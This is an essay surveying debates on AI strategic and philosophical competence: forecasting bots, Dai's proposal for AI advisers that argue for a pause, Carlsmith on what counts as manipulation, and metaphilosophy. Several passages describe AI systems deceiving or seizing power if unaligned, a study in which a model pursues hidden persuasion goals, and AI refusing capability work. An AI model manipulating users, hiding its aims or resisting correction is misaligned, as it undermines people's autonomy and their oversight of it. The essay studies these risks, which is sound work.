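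Still, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he now thinks AI is close to human performance, which he did not think a year earlier. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the matter, but bots held five of the top ten places in a public Metaculus contest when he wrote.

### Questions that never resolve

Leaders who must decide whether to train a successor want answers to questions that no forecasting tournament could score, such as how much six months of safety research would reduce the danger. How much should a good forecasting record reassure them?

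A good record on short-term forecasts should somewhat reassure people deciding whether to trust an AI system's strategic judgment, because some good forecasting habits are also useful for long-term strategic questions. Metaculus instructs its own bots to work out what will happen if nothing changes, then describe one way the answer could be yes and one way it could be no. An adviser on successor systems should do the same. And if a system were overconfident about events three months away, there would be little reason to trust it about events ten years away.

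But a habit that works on ordinary questions can fail on the most important ones. The same instructions include advice to lean towards the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for forecasting Tesla's deliveries, but it could be terrible for forecasting what a system more capable than any before it will do. A bot that followed it too closely might have an excellent record until it failed to predict a disaster.

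The scores are some evidence that skill varies with the type of question. In the spring tournament, the bots beat the professionals on numerical questions and lost on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though Metaculus warns that the samples were small. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that language models have an advantage on questions that require looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. Decisions about successors come with little data and few base rates.

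A reader commenting on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay about AI advisers, suggests that AI abilities are this uneven because AI systems need far more data than people do to learn a skill. They can therefore become superhuman in mathematics and programming, where data and feedback are plentiful, while lagging in philosophy and long-range strategy. If that is right, forecasting is partly like mathematics, since thousands of forecasting questions resolve every year. Good forecasting scores would then be weak evidence of strategic ability unless someone showed separately that the skill carries over.

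### Strategic competence and the case for a pause

Strategic competence is skill at making large decisions, such as when to build a stronger system, under uncertainty and with little feedback. It includes forecasting, noticing which questions matter, dividing effort between them, and keeping options open in case the forecasts are wrong.

People often make strategic judgments badly. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt worries that developers will keep building more capable systems, possibly using safety as an excuse, and will put off preparing for a handoff because it sounds more frightening than building those systems. A good adviser should warn them about both mistakes.

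Wei Dai's *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026) suggests that better strategic judgment in AI might itself prevent a catastrophe. Dai is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. If roughly human-level systems are aligned and are good enough strategists, they may see that they are not yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to manage this process safely. They could then explain the danger to people and help them arrange a pause.

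Dai had hoped to make AI systems better at philosophy so that they could guide the whole transition to more powerful AI. He now thinks this may be too hard. Strategy has some of the same difficulties, including sparse feedback and dependence on human evaluation. But people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is, and a system could build on skill at smaller strategic problems, which are easier to train it on.

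Other writers had proposed that AI systems refuse to work on making AI more capable. Dai objects that the systems might not be good enough strategists to refuse, just as many people who could refuse such work do not. He also argues that a company would treat refusal as a form of misalignment, which it could probably correct with standard methods. He would rather the systems give advice and work with people who can act on it.

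His proposal requires a system to recognise its own incompetence, and the least competent systems may be the worst at doing so. The guessing rates are not encouraging, although recalling facts is very different from judging one's own strategic ability.

The most serious objection, which Dai raises himself, is that the plan could backfire if the systems are not aligned. A system that can tell when a pause is needed can also work out when to seize power and whom to deceive. The proposal is therefore only for people who are already fairly confident about the alignment of near-human-level systems and worry about the systems that come after them.

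Even if its systems are aligned, a developer might train them not to give the unwelcome advice. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, which supports the general idea, warns that developers will have an incentive to remove their systems' concerns about AI development. One commenter on Dai's proposal fears that such training would work and leave systems strongly biased against assessing the risk accurately. Such systems could pass every test of honesty, because they would believe the danger was small.

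A system that has learned to please its users may tell ambitious leaders what they hope to hear, even if nobody intends it to. The essay on AI advisers compares a good adviser to a doctor, who serves a patient's health even when the patient would prefer different advice, and who also has duties to the public.

Another objection is that the obstacle is coordination rather than a lack of insight. Plenty of people already think rushing to build superintelligence is a bad idea, as a commenter on Dai's proposal points out, but they can't coordinate the world. Even OpenAI, which did pause, worried about falling behind, and another advocate of stopping, even a very intelligent one, would not remove that worry.

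AI advisers might help rivals and governments coordinate if they all consulted them and got the same advice. One commenter hopes that an impartial system could find a cooperative plan that suits everyone, but has worried in the past that no such plan exists. Advice could also divide people. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* describes a world in which some groups listen to cautious models while others race ahead. Developers who would have held back if they trusted the rest to do the same would then have reason to race whatever the others did. The essay expresses hope that new scientific institutions and structured debate between models could reconcile the models' advice, but nobody has shown that they would do so in time.

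Strategic competence still has some value, even though the objection about coordination is strong. A company with a few months' lead has to decide how to use that time, and good advice could help even if a worldwide pause is unachievable. To help bring about a pause, the systems would have to do more than give advice. Dai expects them to argue and persuade, and a system much better at persuasion than the people it talks to would need to distinguish persuasion from manipulation.

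## Philosophical competence as extending concepts to new cases

An AI adviser that argues for a pause has to know where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Experiments can't settle this, because it depends on what people mean by "manipulation" and on how the concept applies to an adviser much smarter than they are. In an essay from January 2026, Carlsmith argues that AI systems will face questions like this constantly and that people will often be unable to answer on their behalf.

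Conceptual work includes futurism and political argument, but he focuses on one thing philosophers do, working out how a concept applies to cases people don't normally consider. For example, a philosopher might propose that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose a woman glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief about the time is true, and she has good reason to trust the clock, but most people would deny that she knows the time. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, and it shows that the definition needs more work.

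Carlsmith compares extending concepts to new cases with a familiar problem in machine learning. A model learns from a limited range of examples and may behave unpredictably outside that range. People's intuitions about a concept also come from a limited range of cases, and those intuitions become less sure as the cases get stranger.

AI systems will often face unfamiliar situations. Developers test them where they can do little harm, and their good behaviour then has to carry over to situations where they could do great harm. A world transformed by AI will also raise new cases. And a system guided by human concepts such as honesty will apply them to decisions no person has faced, because it knows and can do so much more than people.

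### Adjusting principles and judgments

The usual method for extending concepts in moral and political philosophy is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls proposed. Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as revising principles and judgments until they fit each other, using any relevant arguments and theories.

Suppose someone starts with the principle that an honest person never says anything false. She then thinks of an adviser who misleads a client by selecting true statements. That seems dishonest, so she adopts a new principle, that an honest person never tries to create a false belief. Next she thinks of a man who invents an errand to get his friend to a surprise party. This had seemed honest to her, but it breaks the new principle. She likes the principle enough to keep it, so this time she changes her judgment and decides that the trick was dishonest but harmless. She reaches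 equilibrium when her principles and judgments agree and she sees no reason to revise either.

Her principle still doesn't settle the case of the AI system that can write either of two truthful memos, one that will lead the company to wait and one that will lead it to go ahead. Neither memo has to create a false belief. If choosing between them to get a particular decision still seems dishonest, she needs to adjust her principle further, and so does an AI system that wants to be honest in her sense.

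The method does not guarantee a single answer. Two people who start from different judgments may reach different conclusions, and so may one person who considers the same cases in a different order. Knight cites a 2015 experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of cases affected the judgments of professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

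Unfamiliar cases add to the difficulty. A set of lecture slides on moral psychology, *reflective equilibrium*, describes a dilemma in which people have no good reason to trust their immediate judgments about unfamiliar situations, but also no good reason to generalise if they start only from judgments about familiar ones. Anyone extending a concept to a superhuman adviser has to start in one of these two ways.

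DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, suspects it would be a mistake to define the philosophy AI systems should do as reflective equilibrium. Carlsmith presents reflective equilibrium as the typical method but does not define that philosophy by it. Other critics doubt that anyone can specify good philosophical reasoning for a machine without a better theory of what philosophy is.

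### Why "human-like" and not "correct"

Carlsmith wants AI systems to be good at what he calls human-like philosophy, which is philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He avoids the word "correct" because some philosophical questions may have no correct answer.

One of his examples is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People have moral practices for nearby cases, such as experimenting on human volunteers and farming animals, but there may be no single right way to extend those practices to this one. People might still care a great deal about how an AI system does so. They might want it to extend the practices the way they would themselves after careful thought, even though they could not describe that way in advance and it may be complicated and peculiar to humans.

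If so, teaching philosophy to an AI system would be more like raising a child in a particular culture than like teaching the system physics, where any intelligent being might reach the same results. If there is a correct way to do philosophy, humans would presumably endorse it on reflection, and the two aims would be nearly the same.

But humans don't all reason alike. Wei Dai, replying to Carlsmith, points out that people disagree so much that a good deal of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to either impose their own philosophical tradition on everyone else or have AI systems somehow reproduce the whole range of human traditions, and he finds neither option acceptable. Carlsmith accepts that different people might endorse different kinds of philosophy. He treats this as a version of the older question of whose aims an AI system should serve, and leaves it open. That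 is reasonable if the goal is only to describe the technical problem, but a developer preparing a handoff would have to answer it.

An AI system's thinking does not have to match human thinking exactly. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both behave honestly whenever it matters, and Carlsmith thinks the same could be true of a person and an AI system. But he adds that philosophy often matters most in subtle cases, where small differences between two concepts are most likely to lead to different actions.

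### Being able to do it and actually doing it

An AI system might write an excellent essay on when advice becomes manipulation and then ignore it when advising a company's leaders. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes the capability to do human-like philosophy well from the disposition to reason that way when a decision calls for it.

He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have this capability. A superintelligence could work out how humans would extend their ethics to a new case, much as it could work out other facts about them. But developers may want to rely on AI systems well before that point, which could cause problems. Under Greenblatt's plan, the first systems to receive a handoff would be only slightly more capable than the work requires, so they would need philosophical skill early.

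Carlsmith worries more about disposition, partly because it is hard to reward. A developer who wants a system to forecast carefully can grade it on questions that have already resolved, but ethics has no such questions. People can observe which moral views became popular over time, but popularity does not show that the views were right.

Training for good behaviour could also weaken the disposition. Wei Dai's *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* describes a system whose training rewards it for being confident that the values humans gave it are right. Such a system might learn to suppress any reasoning that raises doubts about those values, or to acknowledge uncertainty about ethics in general without applying it to its own values. In either case, the system could discuss most of philosophy skilfully and still reason badly about its own aims, where its developers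 most need it to reason well.

### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of a concept that AI systems must extend well. He thinks people care deeply about not being manipulated, and that it would be an existential catastrophe if AI systems systematically manipulated humanity. Yet philosophers have not agreed on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) surveys the main proposals and finds clear counterexamples to each.

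| What makes an influence manipulative | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| The person is unaware of it | Subliminal advertising, if it worked | Guilt trips and nagging, which are manipulative but obvious |
| It does not work through reasons | Exploiting how people react to the wording of a risk | Dressing up for a job interview, which seems innocent |
| It tricks the person into a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention | Iago's treatment of Othello | Peer pressure, which need not involve a trick |
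| It applies pressure that falls short of coercion | Emotional blackmail | Misdirection, which involves no pressure |

Some philosophers define manipulation as trickery or pressure, but this doesn't explain why two such different things belong together. Others, including Shlomo Cohen in a 2025 book, argue that no definition will work and that influences only resemble the clear cases to varying degrees. If Cohen is right, no sharp line separates manipulation from other influence, so an AI system can't rely on one to avoid manipulating people.

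People mostly manage without a definition of manipulation because they influence each other within fairly narrow limits, which a superhuman adviser would exceed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Between two people, that description covers a small class of suspicious behaviour. But someone who talks to a system that can predict her reactions in detail will almost never fully understand how it is influencing her. Read literally, the description would cover most of what the system told her, including excellent advice. The system would have to work out which part of the idea of manipulation people care about.

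Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die, so a surgeon can predict how the wording may affect a patient's choice. The surgeon has to use one description or the other, or give both and choose which comes first. Some philosophers conclude that choosing deliberately between them is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges this conclusion with the example of a man on a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that does not excuse him if he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

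Most of the influence human advisers have through presentation is accidental, since they rarely know how a particular reader will react to the order of two paragraphs. A system that could foresee the decision each wording would produce could hardly influence anyone by accident. It could pick a wording at random, but then it would knowingly leave an important decision to chance. It could always use the same template, but somebody would have had to choose that template, and the system could still predict the decision it would produce.

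### Truthful persuasion with a hidden aim

Experiments on today's models suggest that the familiar signs of manipulation are a poor guide to how much an AI system influences people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a question of public policy, finance or health. They then either discussed it with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one answer, or read cards that favoured one answer.

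The researchers gave the model the same kind of hidden goal in two groups of conversations. They instructed it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, in the first group and told it not to deceive anyone in the second. On public policy, 30.3% of its responses in the first group contained at least one of eight such tactics, compared with 8.8% in the second. Participants in both groups changed their views more than the people who read the cards, but the researchers found no significant difference in that change between the two groups.

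On health, however, only the model instructed to manipulate reversed people's opinions more often than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics does not consistently predict how well it changes minds. They also cite earlier experiments in which AI models were more persuasive than humans paid to persuade, mainly because the models offered more factual information.

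It is unclear whether the second group of conversations was manipulative. The model mostly avoided the usual tricks, but it kept its goal from the people it talked to. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion partly by its transparent goals, so a persuader who uses only facts but hides its aim is at best a doubtful case of it. Aims are also hard to see from outside. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that tells someone to stand up. The agent may be helping her if it sends the message because her vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploiting her if it does so mainly to satisfy an insurer's rules. A monitor that reads only the message could not distinguish the two cases.

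None of these studies involves a system that can steer people at will. But they suggest that a developer cannot solve the problem by giving an AI system a list of forbidden tactics, because the system could follow the list and still greatly influence people's decisions.

### When the AI system cannot ask

Carlsmith gives three reasons why the system may be unable to use the obvious remedy, which is to ask people what they would count as manipulation.

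People may not understand the case. He imagines a superintelligence trying to determine whether a strange form of interaction, involving a million bots and a complicated data structure, is manipulative. The superintelligence may be unable to explain the situation to a human. A summary simple enough to follow might leave out the features that make the case difficult.

There may also be no time to wait for a reply, which Greenblatt expects to be the case for any developer with rivals. In a negotiation with another company's AI systems, the chance to act could pass long before anyone replied. Lack of time is the easiest of the three obstacles to remove, since a developer could accept the delay.

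Finally, the way the system words a question may determine the answer. Suppose it wants to ask the company's leaders whether opening a memo to them with the danger of catastrophe would be manipulative. It can foresee that they will object if it calls this "emphasising frightening outcomes" and approve if it calls it "putting the most serious risk first". Both descriptions are accurate. To choose between them fairly, the system must already know what fair influence is, which is what it was trying to find out.

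People could reduce this last obstacle, though more time or cleverer leaders would not remove it. They could settle some rules before a particular decision comes up, when the system has less reason to prefer one answer. They could also require the system to show them several wordings and predict how they would respond to each. But the system would be presenting those predictions too, and rules made in advance need interpreting when a new kind of case arrives, so the system would itself still have to extend the concept, though from a better starting point.

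### Weak philosophical competence and wisdom concepts

Safety decisions may not require skill at every kind of philosophical question. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, suggests that good safety work may need enough philosophical competence to recognise which directions are safer. When a reader, Will Aldred, asked what this meant, Cotton-Barratt distinguished two kinds. Strong philosophical competence covers all philosophical questions, including whether moral claims can be true at all. Weak philosophical competence is skill at complex questions that have empirical answers nobody can yet test for, but where a clear framework may lead to better predictions.

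Whether a proposed successor will betray its developers is a question of the second sort. Events could settle it, but the company has to decide before they do. Developers can also train and test for weak competence. They could build small artificial problems whose answers they know, ask AI systems to reason about them without running the decisive experiment, and see which training methods produce the best reasoning.

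Cotton-Barratt thinks weak competence is what a system needs to work out how to build stronger systems that are roughly safe. He treats the central question as an empirical one about whether the new system would do something its users would ultimately regard as terrible if they were well informed. Aldred objected that theoretical physics also fits the definition, and that a system could excel at physics but fail to recognise what people would find terrible. Cotton-Barratt replied that he would expect more general skill from a system that did well in several such fields without special training.

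To predict what well-informed people would think, the system must also have some idea of what distinguishes properly informing people from manipulating them. If two truthful explanations would lead people to opposite verdicts, no observation will show which verdict is the informed one. The prediction therefore looks like an empirical matter only after someone has settled the philosophical question of what counts as properly informing people.

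Some AI safety researchers use the term "wisdom concepts" for ideas that help define what a catastrophic mistake is, but on which nobody can clearly verify that one view is more correct than another. Unlike questions that call only for weak competence, questions about wisdom concepts may have no answer that somebody could one day check.

Decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, provides an example. Suppose two rival companies have agreed to slow down, and each lets a copy of the same AI system decide whether to keep the agreement. Each company would gain by secretly racing ahead, whatever the other did, but both would be worse off if both raced than if both slowed down. According to causal decision theory, a copy should consider only the effects of its own choice. It cannot affect what the other copy does, so it should race. According to evidential decision theory, it should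 also treat its choice as evidence of what the other copy will do. Since the two copies will probably reason the same way and reach the same decision, it should slow down.

If both copies race and regret the result, that does not prove causal decision theory wrong. Its defenders can reply that each copy did as well as it could, given what the other was going to do. The two sides disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the outcome cannot settle that. The practical stakes could be large. Carlsmith thinks AI systems with the wrong approach to decision theory might cause catastrophes in conflicts and negotiations.

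Attitudes to risk raise the same difficulty. Suppose a system can either save a million people for certain or take a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving two billion. The gamble saves two million people on average, so a system that maximises the expected number of lives saved will take it. 999 times in a thousand, it will save nobody. When the gamble fails, critics will call the choice a disaster, and the system can answer that the choice was still right because failure was always the likely outcome. Perfect calibration would not settle this disagreement, because both sides accept the same probabilities.

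Leaving such matters to later, wiser AI systems is a problem because the first systems people defer to will already have some attitude towards those matters, and will pass it on or use it to judge which successors are wiser. For example, a system might promise to act as a wiser version of itself would, and define "wiser" by its present assumptions about evidence. If it later abandoned those assumptions, the promise would still commit it to them.

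### How much of this is dangerous

Carlsmith thinks people sometimes exaggerate the importance of philosophy to AI safety. He argues that developers have to take the next few steps well, but don't have to solve consciousness or the nature of morality before they build advanced AI, or even know how they would eventually solve them. He also gives several reasons why philosophical mistakes may do limited damage, and manipulation is a good case for testing each one.

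An AI system does not need subtle philosophy to see that its developers would object if it killed everyone, copied itself out of their computers or lied about its motives. Some manipulation, such as brainwashing and blackmail, is equally easy to recognise. But a system could gain considerable control over people's decisions by less obvious means. Carlsmith also acknowledges, in a footnote, that philosophy itself might lead a system into plainly dangerous behaviour. For example, a system committed to honesty might decide on reflection that other values outweigh honesty, and start knowingly deceiving people.

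Most philosophical errors are survivable. People disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich and often misjudge whether a remark was dishonest, usually without lasting harm. Carlsmith counts an error as existential only if it sends humanity more permanently in the wrong direction, which a single slanted memo would rarely do. Manipulation becomes more dangerous when many copies of one system slant their advice the same way. People recover from bad advice by noticing that something has gone wrong, but the slant affects what they notice, so successful manipulation may produce no complaints that would lead to a correction.

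Carlsmith's third reason is that edge cases often matter less than central ones. Someone who values life might wonder whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer program is alive. Even if it is, it lacks most of what makes a human life valuable, so a mistake would matter little. This reasoning works when a case is on the edge because it lacks most of the important features. But a superhuman adviser's truthful but decisive memo is on the edge because it is unlike anything people have dealt with before, and it still fully affects what they care about, which is whether they are really making the decision themselves.

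He adds that a concept only has to withstand the pressure an AI system puts on it. A system that tries to persuade people as effectively as possible will look for every gap in its concept of manipulation. One that only tries to answer a question fairly has less reason to go near the concept's boundary. This seems the most useful of the limits in practice, because a developer could tell its systems to set out the considerations without arguing for a conclusion. But that restriction would rule out the sort of adviser Wei Dai hopes for, one that actively persuades leaders to pause.

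One reader of the essay objects that a world where the manipulation problem arises would already be "absurdly dangerous". On that view, the sensible response is to avoid building systems with so much power over people, and philosophical skill is a poor substitute for that restraint. The objection is strong for extreme cases, such as the superintelligence and its million bots. It is weaker for the memo case, which requires only a system that knows its readers well and persuades better than most people.

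Carlsmith would leave many delicate questions, such as how to govern space, until safe AI systems can help answer them. He doubts that questions about manipulation can wait, because the systems people turned to for help would probably already be able to manipulate them.

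## Whether philosophy itself must be understood first

Carlsmith's plan to leave delicate questions to later AI systems works only if those systems reason well about philosophy. Wei Dai, a computer engineer with a background in cryptography who has written about AI safety for many years, doubts that anyone yet knows how to ensure this. He argues that people do not understand what makes philosophical reasoning good, so they can neither build it into a machine on purpose nor tell whether a machine has learned it. His preferred remedy is progress in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is, how it makes progress and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. Whether this has to come first was still a live question in June 2026, when the research organisation Forethought interviewed him for *Could AI help solve philosophy?*

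### A method that nobody can describe

People have a fairly good account of how mathematics and science correct themselves through proof and experiment, and even have rough formal models of both. Logic and set theory describe what counts as a proof. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical recipe for learning from data, does something similar for science. It combines the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. No real computer could carry out the whole recipe, but it defines precisely how to combine evidence with a preference for simplicity. Dai, commenting on the essay *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), points out that philosophy has nothing remotely like this.

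Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. It may work on any subject, but it is very slow. People propose ideas, raise objections, answer them and sometimes change their minds, and perhaps no fixed number of rounds would settle every question. Dai compares this to a theoretical computer that can revise its answer any number of times. The computer has solved a problem if it eventually stops revising and its final answer is right, but an observer can never tell whether the current answer is the final one.

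Philosophical answers may be as hard to check as they are to find. One participant in a discussion of Dai's views expected that in every field, checking an answer would be far easier than finding one. Another replied that in chess, confirming that a move is the best available is no easier than finding the best move, because both require looking at every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. Checking a philosophical argument may be similar, since the argument succeeds only if every objection has an answer that survives all further objections.

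### Plausible answers and true ones

Dai objects to the obvious way of teaching philosophy to an AI system, which is to reward answers that people find convincing. He argues that people who start out confused can come to find any of several incompatible philosophies convincing, such as analytic, continental or non-Western philosophy, depending on the path they take. A system trained to convince people could become excellent at any of these without getting closer to the truth.

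Some invented numbers show how large the problem could be. Suppose 1% of the arguments a system can produce are sound. Human judges accept 90% of the sound arguments and only 5% of the unsound ones, which would be impressive for philosophy. Of 10,000 arguments, the judges accept 90 sound ones and 495 unsound ones, so only about 15% of what they accept is sound. If training rewards whatever the judges accept, the system learns to produce more of the unsound arguments they accept. This problem is mostly avoided in mathematics because a proof checker rejects nearly every bad proof.

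Expert judges may not help much, because experts disagree about which philosophy is good. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. Some philosophers would take both, because the predictor has already acted and the extra $1,000 is free. Others would take only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always leave with $1 million. Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) cites the popularity of taking both boxes among professional philosophers as evidence that people often fail to recognise good philosophy. Those philosophers would presumably think that Dai had failed to recognise it. A system rewarded for pleasing experts would learn whichever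 answer its own experts preferred.

One critic replies that everybody ends up relying on plausibility, including a philosopher who works alone and keeps the ideas that seem right to her. But the critic notes that such a philosopher is about as good at judging ideas as she is at producing them, while an AI system may be much better at producing convincing arguments than people are at judging them.

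Dai would use plausibility as a test rather than a training target. Developers would train the system in some other way, have an independent reason to expect good philosophy from it, and then look for answers that seem wrong. This is sensible because a test loses much of its value once developers train a system to pass it. But developers would still need that independent reason, which Dai hopes a theory of philosophy would supply.

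### The comparison with malformed hands

Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares AI doing philosophy with image models drawing hands, a well-known weakness at the time. The models could produce impressive pictures but often gave people four or six fingers, or two thumbs on one hand. Hands take many poses, other objects often hide part of them, and they fill only a small part of most photographs. Some users tried to fix the problem with a separate program that redrew the hands, but it tended to ignore whatever the hands were holding. Others told the model to leave hands out.

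Dai thought developers would solve the problem eventually, because hands have several advantages that philosophy lacks.

| | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Are good training examples scarce? | Yes | Yes |
| Are many of the available examples unhelpful? | Yes, because they are tiny or blurred | Yes |
| Can people easily produce more good examples? | Yes, with a camera | No |
| Do people understand the underlying principles? | Yes | No |
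| Can people easily recognise a failure? | Yes | No |

Image models have since become much better at hands. Dai's comparison, which he calls crude, cannot show that philosophy will stay difficult, but it explains why the usual way of fixing an AI system's weaknesses might not work. Even a child can spot a sixth finger, but readers might adopt a mistaken account of manipulation if it came in clear prose with accurate references.

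In the discussion below the essay, Dai adds that partial progress could be dangerous. Almost nobody trusted the AI systems of early 2024 to do philosophy, because they were obviously bad at it. If later systems appeared to improve more than they had, many people would trust them and could be hard to dissuade. That stage may be close. *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, rates the answers of current models below those of doctoral students but above those of most undergraduates.

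### Five ways to handle philosophical difficulty

Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, starts from the premise that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He lists five ways this might still happen. He had discussed the first three, and their weaknesses, in *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013).

1. **People solve the important problems first and program the answers into the AI.** Philosophers have worked on some of these problems for centuries without settling them. Developers would also have to foresee every philosophical problem that the system could ever meet.
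2. **People solve metaphilosophy and program the method into the AI.** The system could then handle unforeseen problems by itself. But few people have tried to find such a method, and they have made no visible progress.
3. **The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or consults simulations of human philosophers.** Developers would depend on a process that they do not understand, which makes it hard to test. A system that had to become enormously powerful before it could run the simulations might also cause a disaster before it got any answers.
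4. **Everybody agrees to halt technological progress while people think.** They would do this after building advanced AI but before colonising space, and AI systems might help them. The agreement would have to hold for a very long time among rivals who could gain by breaking it.
5. **AI systems stay corrigible and protect their users until the users work out the answers.** Enough users would have to care about getting philosophy right. The systems would also have to protect them from manipulation and from their own permanent mistakes in the meantime.

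Dai concludes that competition, poor coordination and human weaknesses make it hard to follow any of these routes without something going wrong. Greenblatt's handoff plan is closest to the last of them, since it starts with corrigible systems and leaves long-run decisions about values to people.

The argument depends on the list being reasonably complete. One early reader distrusted any claim outside mathematics that something can happen in only so many ways. Dai's 2013 essay mentions a possibility missing from the list, that any superintelligence might turn out to be good at philosophy without special effort, though he saw no way to be confident of this in advance. Anyone who agrees with Carlsmith that most philosophical mistakes are survivable will also find the premise too strong.

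### Designing the reasoning or learning it from examples

Dai calls an AI system "white-box" if its developers understand philosophy well enough to write its method down as an algorithm. To build one, they would need an explicit account of what people do, or should do, when they reason about philosophy, and it would have to be at least as good as the existing accounts of mathematics and science. People who found the account convincing would also have a reason to trust the system's answers even when they could not check them.

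A theory of this kind is probably a long way off. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, estimates that solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades, judging by the pace of similar fields such as the philosophy of mathematics. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* attempts a start by trying to define philosophy and wisdom precisely enough to discuss automating them. It describes wisdom, for example, as rules of thumb for predicting what will really happen if an agent plans and reasons in a given way. This definition is still far from a procedure for answering a philosophical question.

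The alternative is a "black-box" system, which uses human philosophers, or learns from them, without its developers knowing how philosophy works. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities to show what such a system would have to learn:

- proposing new ideas, arguments and objections;
- evaluating the ones that already exist;
- changing how one does both, in the light of past arguments.

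Suppose a philosopher reads about someone who learns the right time from a stopped clock. The philosopher evaluates the definition of knowledge as justified true belief and rejects it. She may also start looking for lucky accidents whenever somebody proposes a definition. Her next paper will contain a counterexample, but it may not show the change in habit that led her to it.

Developers could train a model to copy people's evaluations of philosophical arguments, then search for the arguments it rates most highly. Dai thinks this might work, but he sees no basis for confidence that they could safely leave out the other two activities, proposing ideas and revising the standards used to evaluate them. He expected both to be very hard for machine learning to capture, because there are few examples of original philosophical ideas and nobody can observe the changes in a philosopher's mind. He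 wrote this in 2019, before language models could argue about philosophy at length, and proposing ideas now looks like less of an obstacle. It is still hard to know whether a model revises its standards as a good philosopher would.

A reader of that essay suggested a way to test the result. Developers would build a series of improving models of philosophical reasoning and compare them with each other and with human reasoning kept out of their training. The models could give different answers, as long as each found the others' answers acceptable. If they kept agreeing as they improved, developers could act on what most of them approved. Dai replied that all the models might fail on some class of problem that nobody had thought to test. The ten reassuring safety papers that share one theory have the same weakness, and models trained on the same books would be especially prone to it.

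Somebody also has to choose the examples. A reader of the essay on hands notes that analytic philosophers would find a system trained on Derrida hopeless, and that his followers would say the same of a system trained on analytic work. Dai would like to understand what both traditions are doing before choosing between them. If there is no time for that, he supposes that developers will follow their own taste in philosophy and everyone else will have to hope it turns out well.

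Dai acknowledges that the two routes can be combined. Developers with a partial theory could use it to choose better examples and decide which failures to test for, much as knowledge of anatomy helps people correct a drawing of a hand.

### Acting without knowing the whole path

Carlsmith's view that developers only have to take the next few steps well is also an objection to Dai. People have never known the whole path ahead, and Carlsmith does not think advanced AI changes that. He complains that some writers write as if solving the alignment problem meant guaranteeing the entire future.

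Ordinary life supports his view. Governments regulate medical experiments without an agreed theory of ethics, and they amend the rules when they find a mistake. Requiring complete understanding first would have prevented most moral progress.

Dai answers that some of the next steps may themselves be philosophical. He imagines an otherwise aligned superintelligence when events are moving very fast. It has to decide which alliances to join, how to respond to threats, whether to modify itself and how to protect its user from manipulation. The user may be bad at philosophy, and the system may be unable to predict what the user would conclude after years of thought. Carlsmith accepts part of this, since he thinks mistakes about decision theory or early decisions about space could be catastrophic.

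So they mostly disagree about what people need in order to trust a particular step. Carlsmith's position is convincing for reversible steps, because people will learn from the results. For an irreversible step, somebody has to know beforehand that the system's reasoning is good enough. A theory of philosophy is one way to know that, and Carlsmith's position requires another way.

### Philosophy as an ordinary science

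The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. Theoretical physics may have more in common with philosophy than with experimental physics. Philosophy also advances through small contributions by thousands of researchers, as other sciences do. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* argues that if this view is right, AI systems able to automate the sciences should also be able to automate philosophy. Many copies could work on small problems at once, and nobody would need a special theory first.

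Dai asks why, in that case, people understand the nature of philosophy so much less than the nature of mathematics or physics. The essay leans towards Dai's view, though not confidently.

A less mysterious explanation for the gap is that physics and logic both began as philosophy, but people stopped calling them that once they had reliable methods. The questions still called philosophy are therefore bound to look badly understood. This explanation undermines the idea that philosophy needs a unique mental faculty, but it does not help a developer much, since those questions still lack a reliable method.

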